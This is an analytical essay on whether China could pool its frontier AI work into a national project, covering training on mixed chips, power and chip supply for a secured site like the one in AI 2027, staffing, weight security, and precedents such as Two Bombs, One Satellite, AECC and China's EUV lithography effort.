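Suppose a project has two groups of chips, one half as fast as the other. In a given time, the fast group can do 1 unit of work and the slow group 0.5. If each step is split evenly, the fast group finishes early and waits for the slow one, so together they do 1 unit instead of 1.5. Giving the fast group twice as much work as the slow group restores the 1.5. In a pipeline, an engineer can do this by giving the fast chips 64 of a model's 96 layers and the slow ones 32.

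Tang and colleagues trained models across four makes of AI chip. Each pipeline stage used only one make, and a program searched for the best way to divide the model's layers among the stages. They compared the speed of the mixed cluster with the sum of what each make achieved on its own. With 1,024 chips and a 100-billion-parameter model, the mixed cluster ran at 104% of that sum, and a mix of three makes reached 109%. The mixed clusters could exceed the sum because the program assigned the early pipeline stages, which need the most memory, to chips with plenty of it.

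Those figures depend on processing a lot of text in each step, because more text keeps the pipeline full. When the researchers used only as much text per step as for a single make of chip, the speeds fell to 77% and 90%. A developer can't keep adding text to each step, because beyond a certain amount, more text hardly improves learning. In another test, dividing the layers equally made each step 26% longer. The largest experiment used 2,432 chips, but of only two makes.

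BAAI reported in 2024 that it had also trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a mix of Nvidia chips and chips from the Chinese maker Iluvatar.

Dividing the layers carefully still leaves other problems, including memory. Chip D had more than one and a half times the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 but only 32 GB of memory. On its own, it trained the 100-billion-parameter model more slowly than chips A and B, which had lower peak speeds than the A100. A planner who divided work by peak speed, the measure behind China's official compute totals, would give chip D far too much work.

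Chips also round and add numbers differently, and the small discrepancies can build up. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each make of chip and compared its error with the same run on an A100. The results differed by 0.4% to 1.2%, which the team considered acceptable, but a frontier run has many thousands of steps. Some chips lack number formats that others support. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 mostly in an 8-bit format that Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C don't support.

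Software that moves data between chips usually assumes that they all come from one maker. *HetCCL* (2026) reports that existing libraries do not work well on clusters that mix Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Tang and colleagues wrote a library that moves data directly between chips from different makers. When they sent the data through the servers' main processors instead, each training step took 10% longer.

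Engineers also have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's CUDA to each Chinese chip. The team behind the image generator JuZhou 1.0 used only 224 Sugon accelerators but still needed substantial help from Sugon's engineers, according to *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). *Deploying Atmospheric and Oceanic AI Models on Chinese Hardware and Framework* (2025) found that, after adaptation, an ocean model's training speed on the Ascend 910B was within 5% of its speed on an A100. But frontier laboratories constantly change their model designs and would have to repeat some of this work each time. Wang Hui, who leads Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink project on mixed chips, told Huanqiu that Chinese efforts to solve these problems are scattered and lack a common framework.

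Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every 53 minutes and one of 100,000 has one every five minutes. Good chips fail less often. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. In a mixed pipeline, a spare chip of a different make may not have enough memory or speed to replace a broken one.

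DiLoCo could avoid some of these problems by giving each site a single make of chip. The sites would then exchange only weights, and small differences in rounding would matter less because the copies of the model drift apart anyway. Douillard and colleagues tried something similar with two generations of Google chips. The slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and waiting for every group wasted 16% of the time. A version that waited only briefly wasted none, and its 2-billion-parameter model scored about as well. But both generations came from the same maker and used its software, unlike a mix of Huawei and Nvidia chips.

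### Training on Chinese chips alone

A large cluster of identical Chinese chips would avoid mixing. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950, a system of 8,192 Ascend chips due at the end of 2026. Its planned peak of 8 EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers equals that of about 4,000 H100s. Huawei also plans to link 64 of these systems into a cluster of more than 520,000 chips, equal to about 260,000 H100s. On paper, that is enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 150 days. But the cluster would take almost as many chips as Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026, so building even one would require a major decision about which other users to leave without chips.

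Using so many weaker chips also increases the traffic between them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with current technology, moving data makes three-month training runs inefficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A cluster that needs two chips to match each H100 would probably reach its limit at a lower FLOP count.

Chinese clusters have a mixed record. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, a 2024 paper, concluded that a cluster of 18,432 Chinese accelerators was good enough to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. In 2025 Huawei reported training its 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed. That is respectable for such a model, though Huawei had access to the engineers who designed the chips. Sugon's 100,000-accelerator cluster is much larger, but its size doesn't show how well it trains models.

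Zhipu trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Ascend chips. Some outlets reported the same of GLM-5, its much larger language model, but Reuters mentioned Chinese chips only for running it. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, as officials had encouraged it to, but couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips to run the model.

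DeepSeek's failure suggests that ordering a leading laboratory to use Ascend chips could delay it by months. Chinese chips and software have improved since then, though, so a frontier run on Ascend chips may now be possible. A national project would probably keep its best Nvidia clusters for the most demanding training, at least at first, and look for other uses for its other chips.

### Giving each site a different job

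*AI 2027* describes an easier way to combine data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine one Chinese campus pretraining a model while another works on synthetic data and a third runs experiments. Each job stays on chips that work well together, and the sites exchange only finished results.

| Job | What travels between sites | Suitable chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Nothing until the run ends | The largest cluster of fast, identical chips |
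| Synthetic data | A model, then the text it produces | Almost any that can run the model |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | New weights regularly, then text | Distant or slower chips with fast memory |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | Text in, new weights out | One good cluster |
| Experiments | Code and results | Medium-sized clusters, preferably like the one used for pretraining |

Generating synthetic data is the easiest job to move because text takes up so little space. At four bytes each, the 100 trillion good tokens in the estimate by ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia would take up 400 TB, which a 400 Gbit/s link could send in a little over two hours. Sites could generate the tokens for months without communicating with each other.

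Reinforcement learning needs more coordination, but most of its computation can also run at distant sites. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, the machines that produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Epoch AI explains that attempts can come from a version of the model two to five updates old, so distant sites can keep working while new weights arrive. Sending the weights of a trillion-parameter model takes 40 seconds over a 400 Gbit/s link, or 20 seconds if they are sent as 8-bit numbers.

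Chips that are good at serving users, such as Nvidia's H20, suit this job, and some weaker chips would do too. A trillion-parameter model in 8-bit numbers takes up 1 TB, so 16 chips with 64 GB each could barely hold it, and a few more would provide working memory. Many municipal data centres have that many chips. *Safactory* (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs models on an all-Ascend cluster and raised the cluster's output by 50% through better tuning. Mixing different chips can still cause problems, because training uses the probability that the model would produce each attempt, and differences in rounding between chips can change that probability.

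Small experiments don't need fast links between sites, but the type of chip still matters. A design that does well on Ascend chips may be slow or unstable on Nvidia's, so a laboratory would want to run at least its final tests on the same kind of chip it will use to train the full model.

A company with several data centres can divide its work this way without help from the government. A national project would add rival companies' machines, including many too old or too far away to be useful for pretraining. The engineering is much easier than for joint pretraining, but the companies would have to trust one another more. To produce attempts on Alibaba's chips, for example, DeepSeek would have to put its best unreleased model on them and replace it with a better one every few hours or days.

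## What would it take to move the work to one secured site?

Companies that don't trust one another with unreleased models might agree to work at a neutral site, such as the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) in *AI 2027*. Beijing could probably build and fill such a site in about two years. China has the electricity and the builders, but the site would need more than a year's supply of new chips, and several thousand researchers would have to move to a city where no frontier firm is based.

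### Power

Tianwan, the nuclear plant beside the fictional CDZ, is in the port city of Lianyungang in Jiangsu province. World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026) reports that the plant's seventh reactor, with a net output of 1.1 GW, entered commercial operation on 1 December 2026. Once the eighth starts up, due in 2027, the plant will have more than 9 GW of capacity and generate over 70 TWh a year. A site that drew 2 GW around the clock, as the CDZ does in February 2027, would use 17.5 TWh a year, about a quarter of the plant's output and roughly what the two newest reactors could supply.

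But all of this electricity already has customers. The first six reactors send about 158 million kWh a day to the East China grid, according to China News Service's *Beyond power generation* (2025), which is close to everything they can produce. Units 3 and 4 also supply heat to make steam for the city's petrochemical works, according to World Nuclear Association's *Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant Steam Supply* (2024). A second nuclear plant is under construction in Lianyungang, partly to meet demand for steam, according to Enerdata's *China starts building unit 1 at Xuwei nuclear plant Phase I*. Still, the grid could replace 2 GW. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) says that China's data centres could use 700 TWh a year by 2030, 40 times as much as the CDZ.

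The bigger problem is that 2 GW is probably too little for two million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate the power and compute of Chinese AI campuses, as in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). The last column of the table scales each campus up to the size of the CDZ.

| Campus | Main chips | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Power for two million |
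|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDZ, February 2027 (fictional) | Mixed | 2,000 MW | 2 million | 2 GW |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 3.6 GW |
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 4.2 GW |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 10.6 GW |

Cooling would add to these figures. The H20 looks especially bad because it does little arithmetic per watt. At the VNET campus's ratio, the five million H100-equivalents that the CDZ has by August 2027 would need 9 GW, about as much as the whole of Tianwan. Nvidia's newest chips need far less power for the same work. The scenario's figure is achievable in principle, but only with them, and China has trouble getting them.

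A 2 GW site would also be enormous by the standards of late 2026. Data centres in Ulanqab, the city in Inner Mongolia that Caixin Global calls China's largest AI computing base, used 4 TWh in the first half of the year, an average of about 0.9 GW across all of them. Epoch AI (2026) expects the biggest AI data centre planned anywhere, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, to reach about 2.3 GW in 2028.

### Chips

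Two million H100-equivalents is slightly more than all the compute ChinaTalk counted inside China in early 2026. To avoid stripping existing data centres, a planner would have to fill the site with new chips.

China's official compute totals rose during 2026 at a rate of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year, from domestic production and imports. If every new chip went to the site, filling it would take about 15 months. If 80% did, as in *AI 2027*, it would take a year and a half, and every other user in China would share the other 20%.

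Filling the CDZ with Chinese chips alone would take much longer. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia chips entered China legally. By the first half of 2026, Huawei was shipping chips at a rate of more than 1.1 million a year. If each is equivalent to between half and three-quarters of an H100, Huawei would need two to four years to fill the CDZ on its own. Beijing could save about five months by releasing the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Relying on smuggled chips would be riskier, since Nvidia won't service large clusters of them.

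The site would also be expensive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the VNET campus at $8.4 billion, or about $68,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, two million of them would cost nearly $140 billion, more than four times what ByteDance planned to invest in 2026.

### Construction

Caixin Global reports that a data centre takes 6 to 12 months to build in China, compared with 12 to 24 in the United States, and that builders in Ulanqab can deliver a prefabricated one in 100 days. Those times are for single projects, and large campuses have taken longer.

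VNET began clearing land for its campus in March 2024. Its first building was running in July 2025 and its fourth in December, 21 months after the start. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 MW in the autumn of 2027, three and a half years after work began. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have each taken about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation.

The energy company Envision has been faster. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that it finished the first 120 MW of its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab within a year, at a fifth of the American cost. Envision also built its own wind farms and batteries, so it depended less on the grid (Tom's Hardware, *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*). A 2 GW site would mean building about 17 such phases at once. That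 may be feasible, because the industrial zone around Galaxy already had nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data centre projects.

The grid connection might take as long as the buildings. Large high-voltage substations typically take a year or more, and their transformers have to be ordered early. Floor space shouldn't be a constraint. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) reports that Sugon's cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators fits in a hall of about 2,000 square metres.

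If Beijing gave the order in January 2027 and treated the site as a national emergency, the first buildings could open around the start of 2028, and the site could be full of chips by the middle or end of that year. *AI 2027* allows about eight months, but it assumes the power supply is ready at the start.

### Who would have to move?

There is no census of China's frontier researchers, and companies define the job differently. ByteDance's Seed team has about 1,000 people. When Zhipu and MiniMax were preparing their stock market listings in 2025, Zhipu had roughly 650 research and development staff and MiniMax had just under 300. DeepSeek and Moonshot probably have a few hundred each. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei each have between 300 and 800 people working on large models, the total for these nine companies is between 3,500 and 6,000. A much smaller group, perhaps a few hundred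 people, would seriously set back a training run if they left.

Most of the researchers live in four cities. ByteDance, Moonshot, Zhipu and Baidu are based in Beijing, Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, MiniMax in Shanghai, and Tencent and Huawei in Shenzhen. Tianwan is more than 400 km from Shanghai and more than 600 km from Beijing. The zone might need homes for 15,000 people or more, including families, guards and technicians. Lianyungang, a city of several million, could house them, but it has few employers that would interest a researcher's spouse.

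The computing does not require moving the work to one site. Ulanqab is 350 km from Beijing, and a signal between them takes about 4 milliseconds, so a researcher in Beijing can run experiments there without noticing the distance. The jobs DeepSeek advertised in Ulanqab in April were for building and running a data centre, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Researchers would have to live near the chips only if the site had no connection to the outside world.

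Some researchers would go willingly, because chips are scarce and the site would offer more of them than any Chinese company has. The state could also penalize those who refuse, and it already decides whether some researchers may travel abroad. The project might therefore keep most of its original staff for a year or two.

Recruiting their successors would be harder. Young researchers build their reputations by publishing, and someone who spent three years on secret work would have little to show a future employer. A Chinese student finishing a doctorate in California would have a strong reason to stay there. Vetting would shrink the pool further, because the people with the most useful experience, such as ByteDance's recruits from Google, often have foreign ties.

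The researchers could still read foreign papers, since someone could bring in copies every day. But they would lose access to outside discussion of the papers, including which results others have failed to reproduce. They would also have trouble contributing to shared software such as veRL, whose outside users find and fix errors for free. This isolation would hurt a Chinese project more than an American one, because Chinese laboratories have gained so much from work that others published.

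### What the isolation would protect

RAND's scale for the security of model weights has five levels. Kokotajlo and colleagues put a typical fast-growing technology company at level 2, which keeps out only low-priority attacks by capable hackers. Level 3 is meant to stop disloyal insiders and the best criminal groups, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attacks by states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which considers how an American project should be run, reports that RAND also found companies may be unable to stop determined states without government help. That is a good argument for state involvement, though the state could also help guard the companies' existing data centres.

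A single site allows three main protections. An air gap removes every connection to outside networks, so a hacker in the United States can't reach the machines. Vetting reduces the chance that an employee is a spy. Compartments limit what each employee can see, so a spy on the data team can't copy the model's weights.

Cutting a site off from outside networks does not fully secure it. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian uranium plant, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. A trillion-parameter model's 1 TB of weights fits on a drive smaller than a matchbox, so guards would have to search people as well as monitor cables.

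The air gap would also be more disruptive with Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find Huawei's software prone to crashes and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and others to keep programs running. At an isolated site, those engineers would need clearance and housing, and every software update would have to pass inspection before installation. A delay of a day or two matters a good deal to a team that expects to find and fix several faults in a training run every day, though it would be trivial for a weapon that takes ten years to design.

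Compartments also slow research by restricting the knowledge sharing that a merger is supposed to allow. Alibaba's staff, for example, might not learn what DeepSeek's staff had already tried. Managers would have to decide in advance who needed to know what, which is difficult when a solution may come from an unrelated team.

A narrow connection might be a better compromise than an air gap. If all the site's outgoing links together carried only 1 Mbit/s, sending out that 1 TB model would take three months, long enough for guards to notice. Researchers elsewhere could still send commands and read short results, as long as there weren't too many of them. But the site couldn't serve customers this way. Any model for public use would have to leave the zone, and its weights would be only as safe as the data centres that ran it.

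Protection against sabotage would be useful from the start, but protecting model weights becomes valuable mainly once China has a model that American companies would want. Moonshot gives its best model away, and a laboratory that is behind loses less from a leak than the leader does.

Secrecy would also remove outside critics, who sometimes notice that a model is dangerous before its developers admit it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal substitutes for an American project: a board of technical experts that must approve new training runs, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and a way for employees to raise objections anonymously and have them resolved. These would take time too. A Chinese project could formally adopt all of them, but it is hard to imagine a board that could overrule the General Secretary.

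### Would several guarded campuses do?

Beijing could get much of the benefit of a single secured site by guarding campuses that companies are already building. Three in Ulanqab would total about 2.5 GW if all were built as planned: VNET's 700 MW, Galaxy's 800 MW and a site of about 1 GW that DeepSeek reportedly wants to fill with Huawei chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed its site and that partial operations could start there in late 2027 or early 2028. Envision plans to expand Galaxy to 2 GW and up to a million accelerators, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)*.

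At the VNET campus's ratio of power to compute, 2.5 GW would run about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is less than the CDZ has, but the buildings would be ready sooner than new ones at Tianwan. Cheap electricity in Ulanqab would also save a 1 GW data centre about 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year. The researchers could stay in Beijing and work from a guarded office with its own fibre to the campuses. An accident or attack at one campus would leave the others running.

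The cables between data centres would be the weak point. OpenBrain's campuses in *AI 2027* have the same weakness, and Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure that the junctions between their fibre links would be safe from eavesdroppers. After the theft of its model, OpenBrain closes most outside connections but keeps the links between its training data centres, with extra encryption and monitoring, because cutting them would slow its work too much. A Chinese project would face the same choice between security and speed, although cables within one city are easier to patrol than cables across a continent.

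More campuses also mean more copies of the model to guard. If the sites pretrain a model as a pipeline, each holds only some of its layers, so a thief at one site gets an incomplete model. But in DiLoCo every site has all the weights, as does any site that runs the model to produce attempts for reinforcement learning. A cautious planner could keep the newest model on two or three campuses and use the rest for small experiments. This would give up the CDZ's complete isolation, but thousands of researchers would not have to move, and the project could start with existing data centres.

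## What do China's earlier national projects show?

Between 1955 and 1970, China sent thousands of scientists to guarded sites and built atomic and hydrogen bombs, ballistic missiles and a satellite. Officials still cite this programme, known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", as proof of what the state can do when it concentrates its resources. Similar projects since then have gone more slowly, even when China had a foreign design to copy.

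### Two Bombs, One Satellite

In January 1955, the Party leadership decided to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union trained Chinese engineers, supplied equipment for enriching uranium and delivered rockets for China to copy. It also promised a prototype bomb, but in 1959 it refused to provide it, and a year later it withdrew its experts. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first satellite in April 1970. The first bomb took less than ten years, even though China was poor and went through a catastrophic famine in that time.

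From 1962 a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai decided which ministries had to provide factories, materials and people. Jiang (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, describes the researchers as five "armies", drawn from industry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, universities, defence institutes and local institutions. Jiang works at a state nuclear plant and presents the programme as evidence of the superiority of socialism. The article is good evidence of what officials believe about the programme, but it doesn't reliably explain why the programme worked.

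Foreign knowledge contributed to China's rocket and satellite programme. Erickson (2014) writes that the programme used foreign technology where possible. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California before the United States deported him in 1955.

The task also suited central control. Everyone had known since 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible, and a test in the desert would show whether China's worked. The state owned the factories and employed the physicists, who couldn't leave to join a competitor. The armed forces were the only customer, and they could accept a small number of weapons at a very high price.

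According to the Jamestown Foundation, officials also credit the same system with rapid progress more recently in COVID vaccines, semiconductors and lunar exploration. The Moon programme is a fair comparison for a centralized AGI effort, since the state runs it and is its only customer. The vaccines are a weaker comparison, because several Chinese companies developed competing products.

The Party says that under the "new" whole-of-nation system, the government no longer monopolizes the direction of research or the allocation of resources, and companies now help to shape national strategy (Jamestown Foundation, *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*). But Naughton et al. (2023) see Xi's 2023 reorganisation of science policy as a move towards more centralized direction after several years of bottom-up experiments. Both can be true if the centre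 chooses the missions and leaves companies some say in how to carry them out.

### A merger of engine makers

The closest precedent for merging laboratories is the Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC), which the state created in August 2016 to end its dependence on foreign jet engines. AECC started with 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) from the State Council, the city of Beijing and two state aircraft companies, according to Air Recognition's *China founds AECC state-owned aircraft engine maker*. It had 96,000 employees, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

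AECC's most important military project was the WS-15, an engine for the J-20 stealth fighter that had been in development since the late 1990s. One WS-15 failed in testing in 2015. Another exploded on a test stand in 2018, two years after the merger and just before AECC was due to show the engine to the public. According to a Chinese expert, the engine first flew on a J-20 in 2022. According to Army Recognition, a more recent photograph of a J-20A in factory primer suggests that the WS-15 has reached production aircraft. The War Zone's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* notes that the engine's fuel consumption and time between overhauls are still in question.

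AECC's airliner engine, the CJ-1000A, is further behind. Kok (2026), in *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine*, cites an analyst who expects Chinese certification and the first deliveries in 2027 or 2028, and mass production around 2030. The aircraft maker Comac would benefit from having the engine sooner. In March 2025 it planned to deliver up to 75 of its C919 airliners that year, but it delivered 13, partly because the supply of Western engines was unreliable.

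Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, credits AECC with some of the recent progress. But the state made engines a national priority in its Five-Year Plan the same year as the merger, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new organisation from that of extra money and attention. The merger was also easy, because AECC's 27 units came largely from a single state company, AVIC, and no private owner had to give anything up.

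The history of engines also shows how little a foreign design can help. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine. Both sides had strong reasons to make the transfer work, and observers expected production to start in about ten years. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues report in *Powering Proliferation* that the production line did not turn out home-grown engines until 2013. They estimate that Chinese jet engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones.

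China lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. A turbine blade has to survive 1,600°C and a pull of 10 to 30 tonnes for thousands of hours. Small differences in how a factory casts the metal can determine whether a blade lasts that long. Engineers may need years of testing to find out, and putting everyone under one management doesn't shorten those tests.

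### Chips

Beijing has spent more on semiconductors than on engines, and for years it spread the money widely. It set up three national chip funds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024. Corruption reached the top of the programme. In 2022 investigators detained Ding Wenwu, who ran the first fund, along with several managers of the company that invested the fund's money. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence in 2025 for embezzlement and other crimes.

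The best-known failure was a local project. In November 2017 a district government in Wuhan set up the chipmaker Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC) with a company registered by an individual, Cao Shan, according to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*. The partners planned to spend 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) and make chips as advanced as any in China, and they hired a former TSMC vice-president to run the company. The Wuhan government claimed that HSMC owned the only machine in mainland China capable of making 7-nanometre chips, but SMIC had about ten, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021).

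HSMC never made a chip, and 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion yuan never arrived. The district took over the company in November 2020 and dismissed the staff a few months later. ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* calls HSMC a fraud and says its founders had no background in semiconductors. Supporters of centralization could fairly cite this case, because HSMC had never completed the steps required for national funding, and a single competent agency in Beijing might have investigated Cao Shan, one of the founders, before the city broke ground.

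Beijing has since been trying to combine chip companies. Caixin (2025) reported that the industry was going through its most substantial consolidation in years, as officials turned from building many factories to creating a few national champions. Some industry leaders want to go further. In March 2026 the heads of several large chip companies called their industry "small, fragmented and weak", counting about 3,600 chip designers and more than 180 makers of factory equipment, according to TrendForce. They urged the government to pool money and people to create a Chinese version of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography (printing circuits onto silicon).

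The executives' reasoning is relevant to AI too. Pan and Chen reported that different Chinese institutes had each made progress on the light source, the optics and the stage that holds the silicon wafer, but nobody had combined them into a working lithography machine. The executives blamed this partly on the pursuit of "fame and fortune". When a product has 100,000 parts, an institute that makes one excellent part has nothing to sell until somebody integrates it with the rest. By contrast, an AI company that improves its attention mechanism can use the improvement in its own model within months.

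Huawei has taken on much of the integration. It invests in lithography suppliers and persuades factories to try their machines, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation. Factories lose money whenever an unproven machine spoils their wafers, so someone with influence has to persuade them to take the risk. One analyst describes Huawei's role as project management. Huawei is a private company, but the state supports it in this role.

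Shanghai Aishengna is the best evidence that Beijing will merge competing teams in a technology it considers vital. Two Shanghai state investors set up the state-owned company in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, and it has since absorbed engineers from the state lithography company SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. In July 2026 it began producing chipmaking machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*.

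The results are still modest. Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML typically supplies about 130 comparable ones a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Delays in getting Japanese parts are holding back production, and the design Aishengna inherited from Yuliangsheng reportedly uses lenses from the German company Zeiss.

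Analysts disagree about how well the wider effort has done. American Affairs argues that China's response has defeated the American strategy of cutting off its access to technology. SMIC now makes an advanced phone processor without the most modern lithography machines. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that the same process will yield too few working AI chips, which are much larger and so more likely to contain a flaw. For example, if flaws fall at random and 80% of phone chips work, only about 17% of chips eight times as large would work (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). More would be usable if designers could switch off the faulty parts. A shortage of working AI chips would seriously limit an AGI project.

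### The secret lithography project

The closest recent equivalent to the project in *AI 2027* is China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Only ASML sells these machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when the article was published.

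The project resembles the fictional Centralized Development Zone in many ways. It is part of a chip strategy that Ding Xuexiang's Party commission oversees. Huawei coordinates companies and institutes across the country, and more than 3,000 researchers reportedly take part, nearly as many as work at all of China's frontier AI firms combined. Some recruits from ASML received identity cards in false names and had to use those names even with former colleagues. Huawei employees on chip teams often sleep at work and can't go home during the week, and the most sensitive teams have restricted access to phones. Managers keep the teams apart, so no team knows what the others are doing.

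Beijing can therefore impose the working conditions a secret AGI laboratory would need, including on a private company's staff. It also kept the prototype out of the press for most of a year. But many of the key recruits had recently retired from ASML, and signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan. None of the recruits was running a chatbot whose millions of users would notice if its developers disappeared.

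The state did not have to choose a target, because ASML's machines already worked. Engineers bought parts from older ASML machines on the second-hand market. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of not starting from zero.

By August 2026 the Shenzhen machine had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The power of the light source is one obstacle. A team in Harbin had reached about 100 watts with a different design, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that in October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that the company said used 90% Chinese parts. China has several teams working on different light sources, so even its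 most centralized technology effort allows some competition.

Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. The experts consulted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points out that the pressure on state-backed projects to show results encourages them to publicize prototypes that are far from useful. The bank UBS also thinks an EUV machine is unlikely within ten years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

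These forecasts don't necessarily contradict the government's aim of making chips on the prototype by 2028, or the 2030 date that people close to the project consider more realistic, because making a few working chips is much easier than mass production. ASML had early EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use them commercially until 2019. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history to reach a starting estimate of the late 2030s for commercial Chinese EUV, which they would then adjust for factors such as state support. Dean, who therefore expects the lithography project to take more than a decade, also worked on *AI 2027*, which forecast that China would merge its AI laboratories within about a year.

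### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Four conditions made central control easier in these projects. Frontier AI clearly lacks two of them.

| | Known, fixed target | One main customer | Foreign design to follow | Few private rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs, missiles and satellite | Yes | Yes, the state | Partly, with Soviet help until 1960 | Yes |
| Military jet engines | Mostly | Yes, the armed forces | Yes, British and Russian engines | Yes |
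| EUV lithography | Yes | A few chipmakers | Yes, ASML's machines | Mostly |
| Frontier AI | Disputed | No | Partly | No |

The engine makers met nearly all of these conditions and still needed decades, so meeting them does not guarantee success. Beijing could also create some of them, for instance by paying for an AI laboratory that had no other customers and by buying out or overruling the private owners. It has much less control over whether there is a known target and a design to follow.

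The best argument for applying the national-project model to AI is that the main steps, pretraining and reinforcement learning, are already public, and both work better with more compute. If newcomers can catch up as quickly as Xiaomi did, the remaining obstacle is mostly the supply of chips and data, which governments are good at concentrating.

Slow testing, which held back jet engines, should be less of a problem for AI. Researchers can test an idea on a small model in days, while an engine has to run for thousands of hours to show whether it can withstand the heat. Theft is also more useful in AI. Holderness and colleagues found that China had struggled to turn stolen engine secrets into better engines because its factories lacked the skills to use them. A stolen model's weights are the finished product, and any laboratory with enough suitable chips can run them. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent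 runs the stolen weights of Agent-2, which give the Chinese project something close to a foreign design.

A crash programme also doesn't need a complete technical plan at the start. The leaders of the American Manhattan Project didn't know which way of enriching uranium would work best, so they built plants for several methods at once. A Chinese AGI project could likewise back several approaches if its managers were willing to give scarce chips to ideas they doubted.

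The first argument against applying these precedents to AGI is that its goal is less clear. A test can show whether a bomb works, but researchers define AGI in different ways and have no agreed test for it. Most public information describes how to build models that already exist. Nobody knows whether extending those methods will be enough for AGI, and leading Chinese researchers disagree about it. American companies also keep their newest methods secret, and a Chinese project that tried to match them would have a new goal every few months. A copy of a two-year-old AI model is worth very little, whereas a Chinese copy of a ten-year-old ASML chipmaking machine would still be useful.

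Stealing a model's weights doesn't solve this problem, because the weights don't include the tacit knowledge of the people who made the model. A laboratory without that knowledge would have to steal the next model too.

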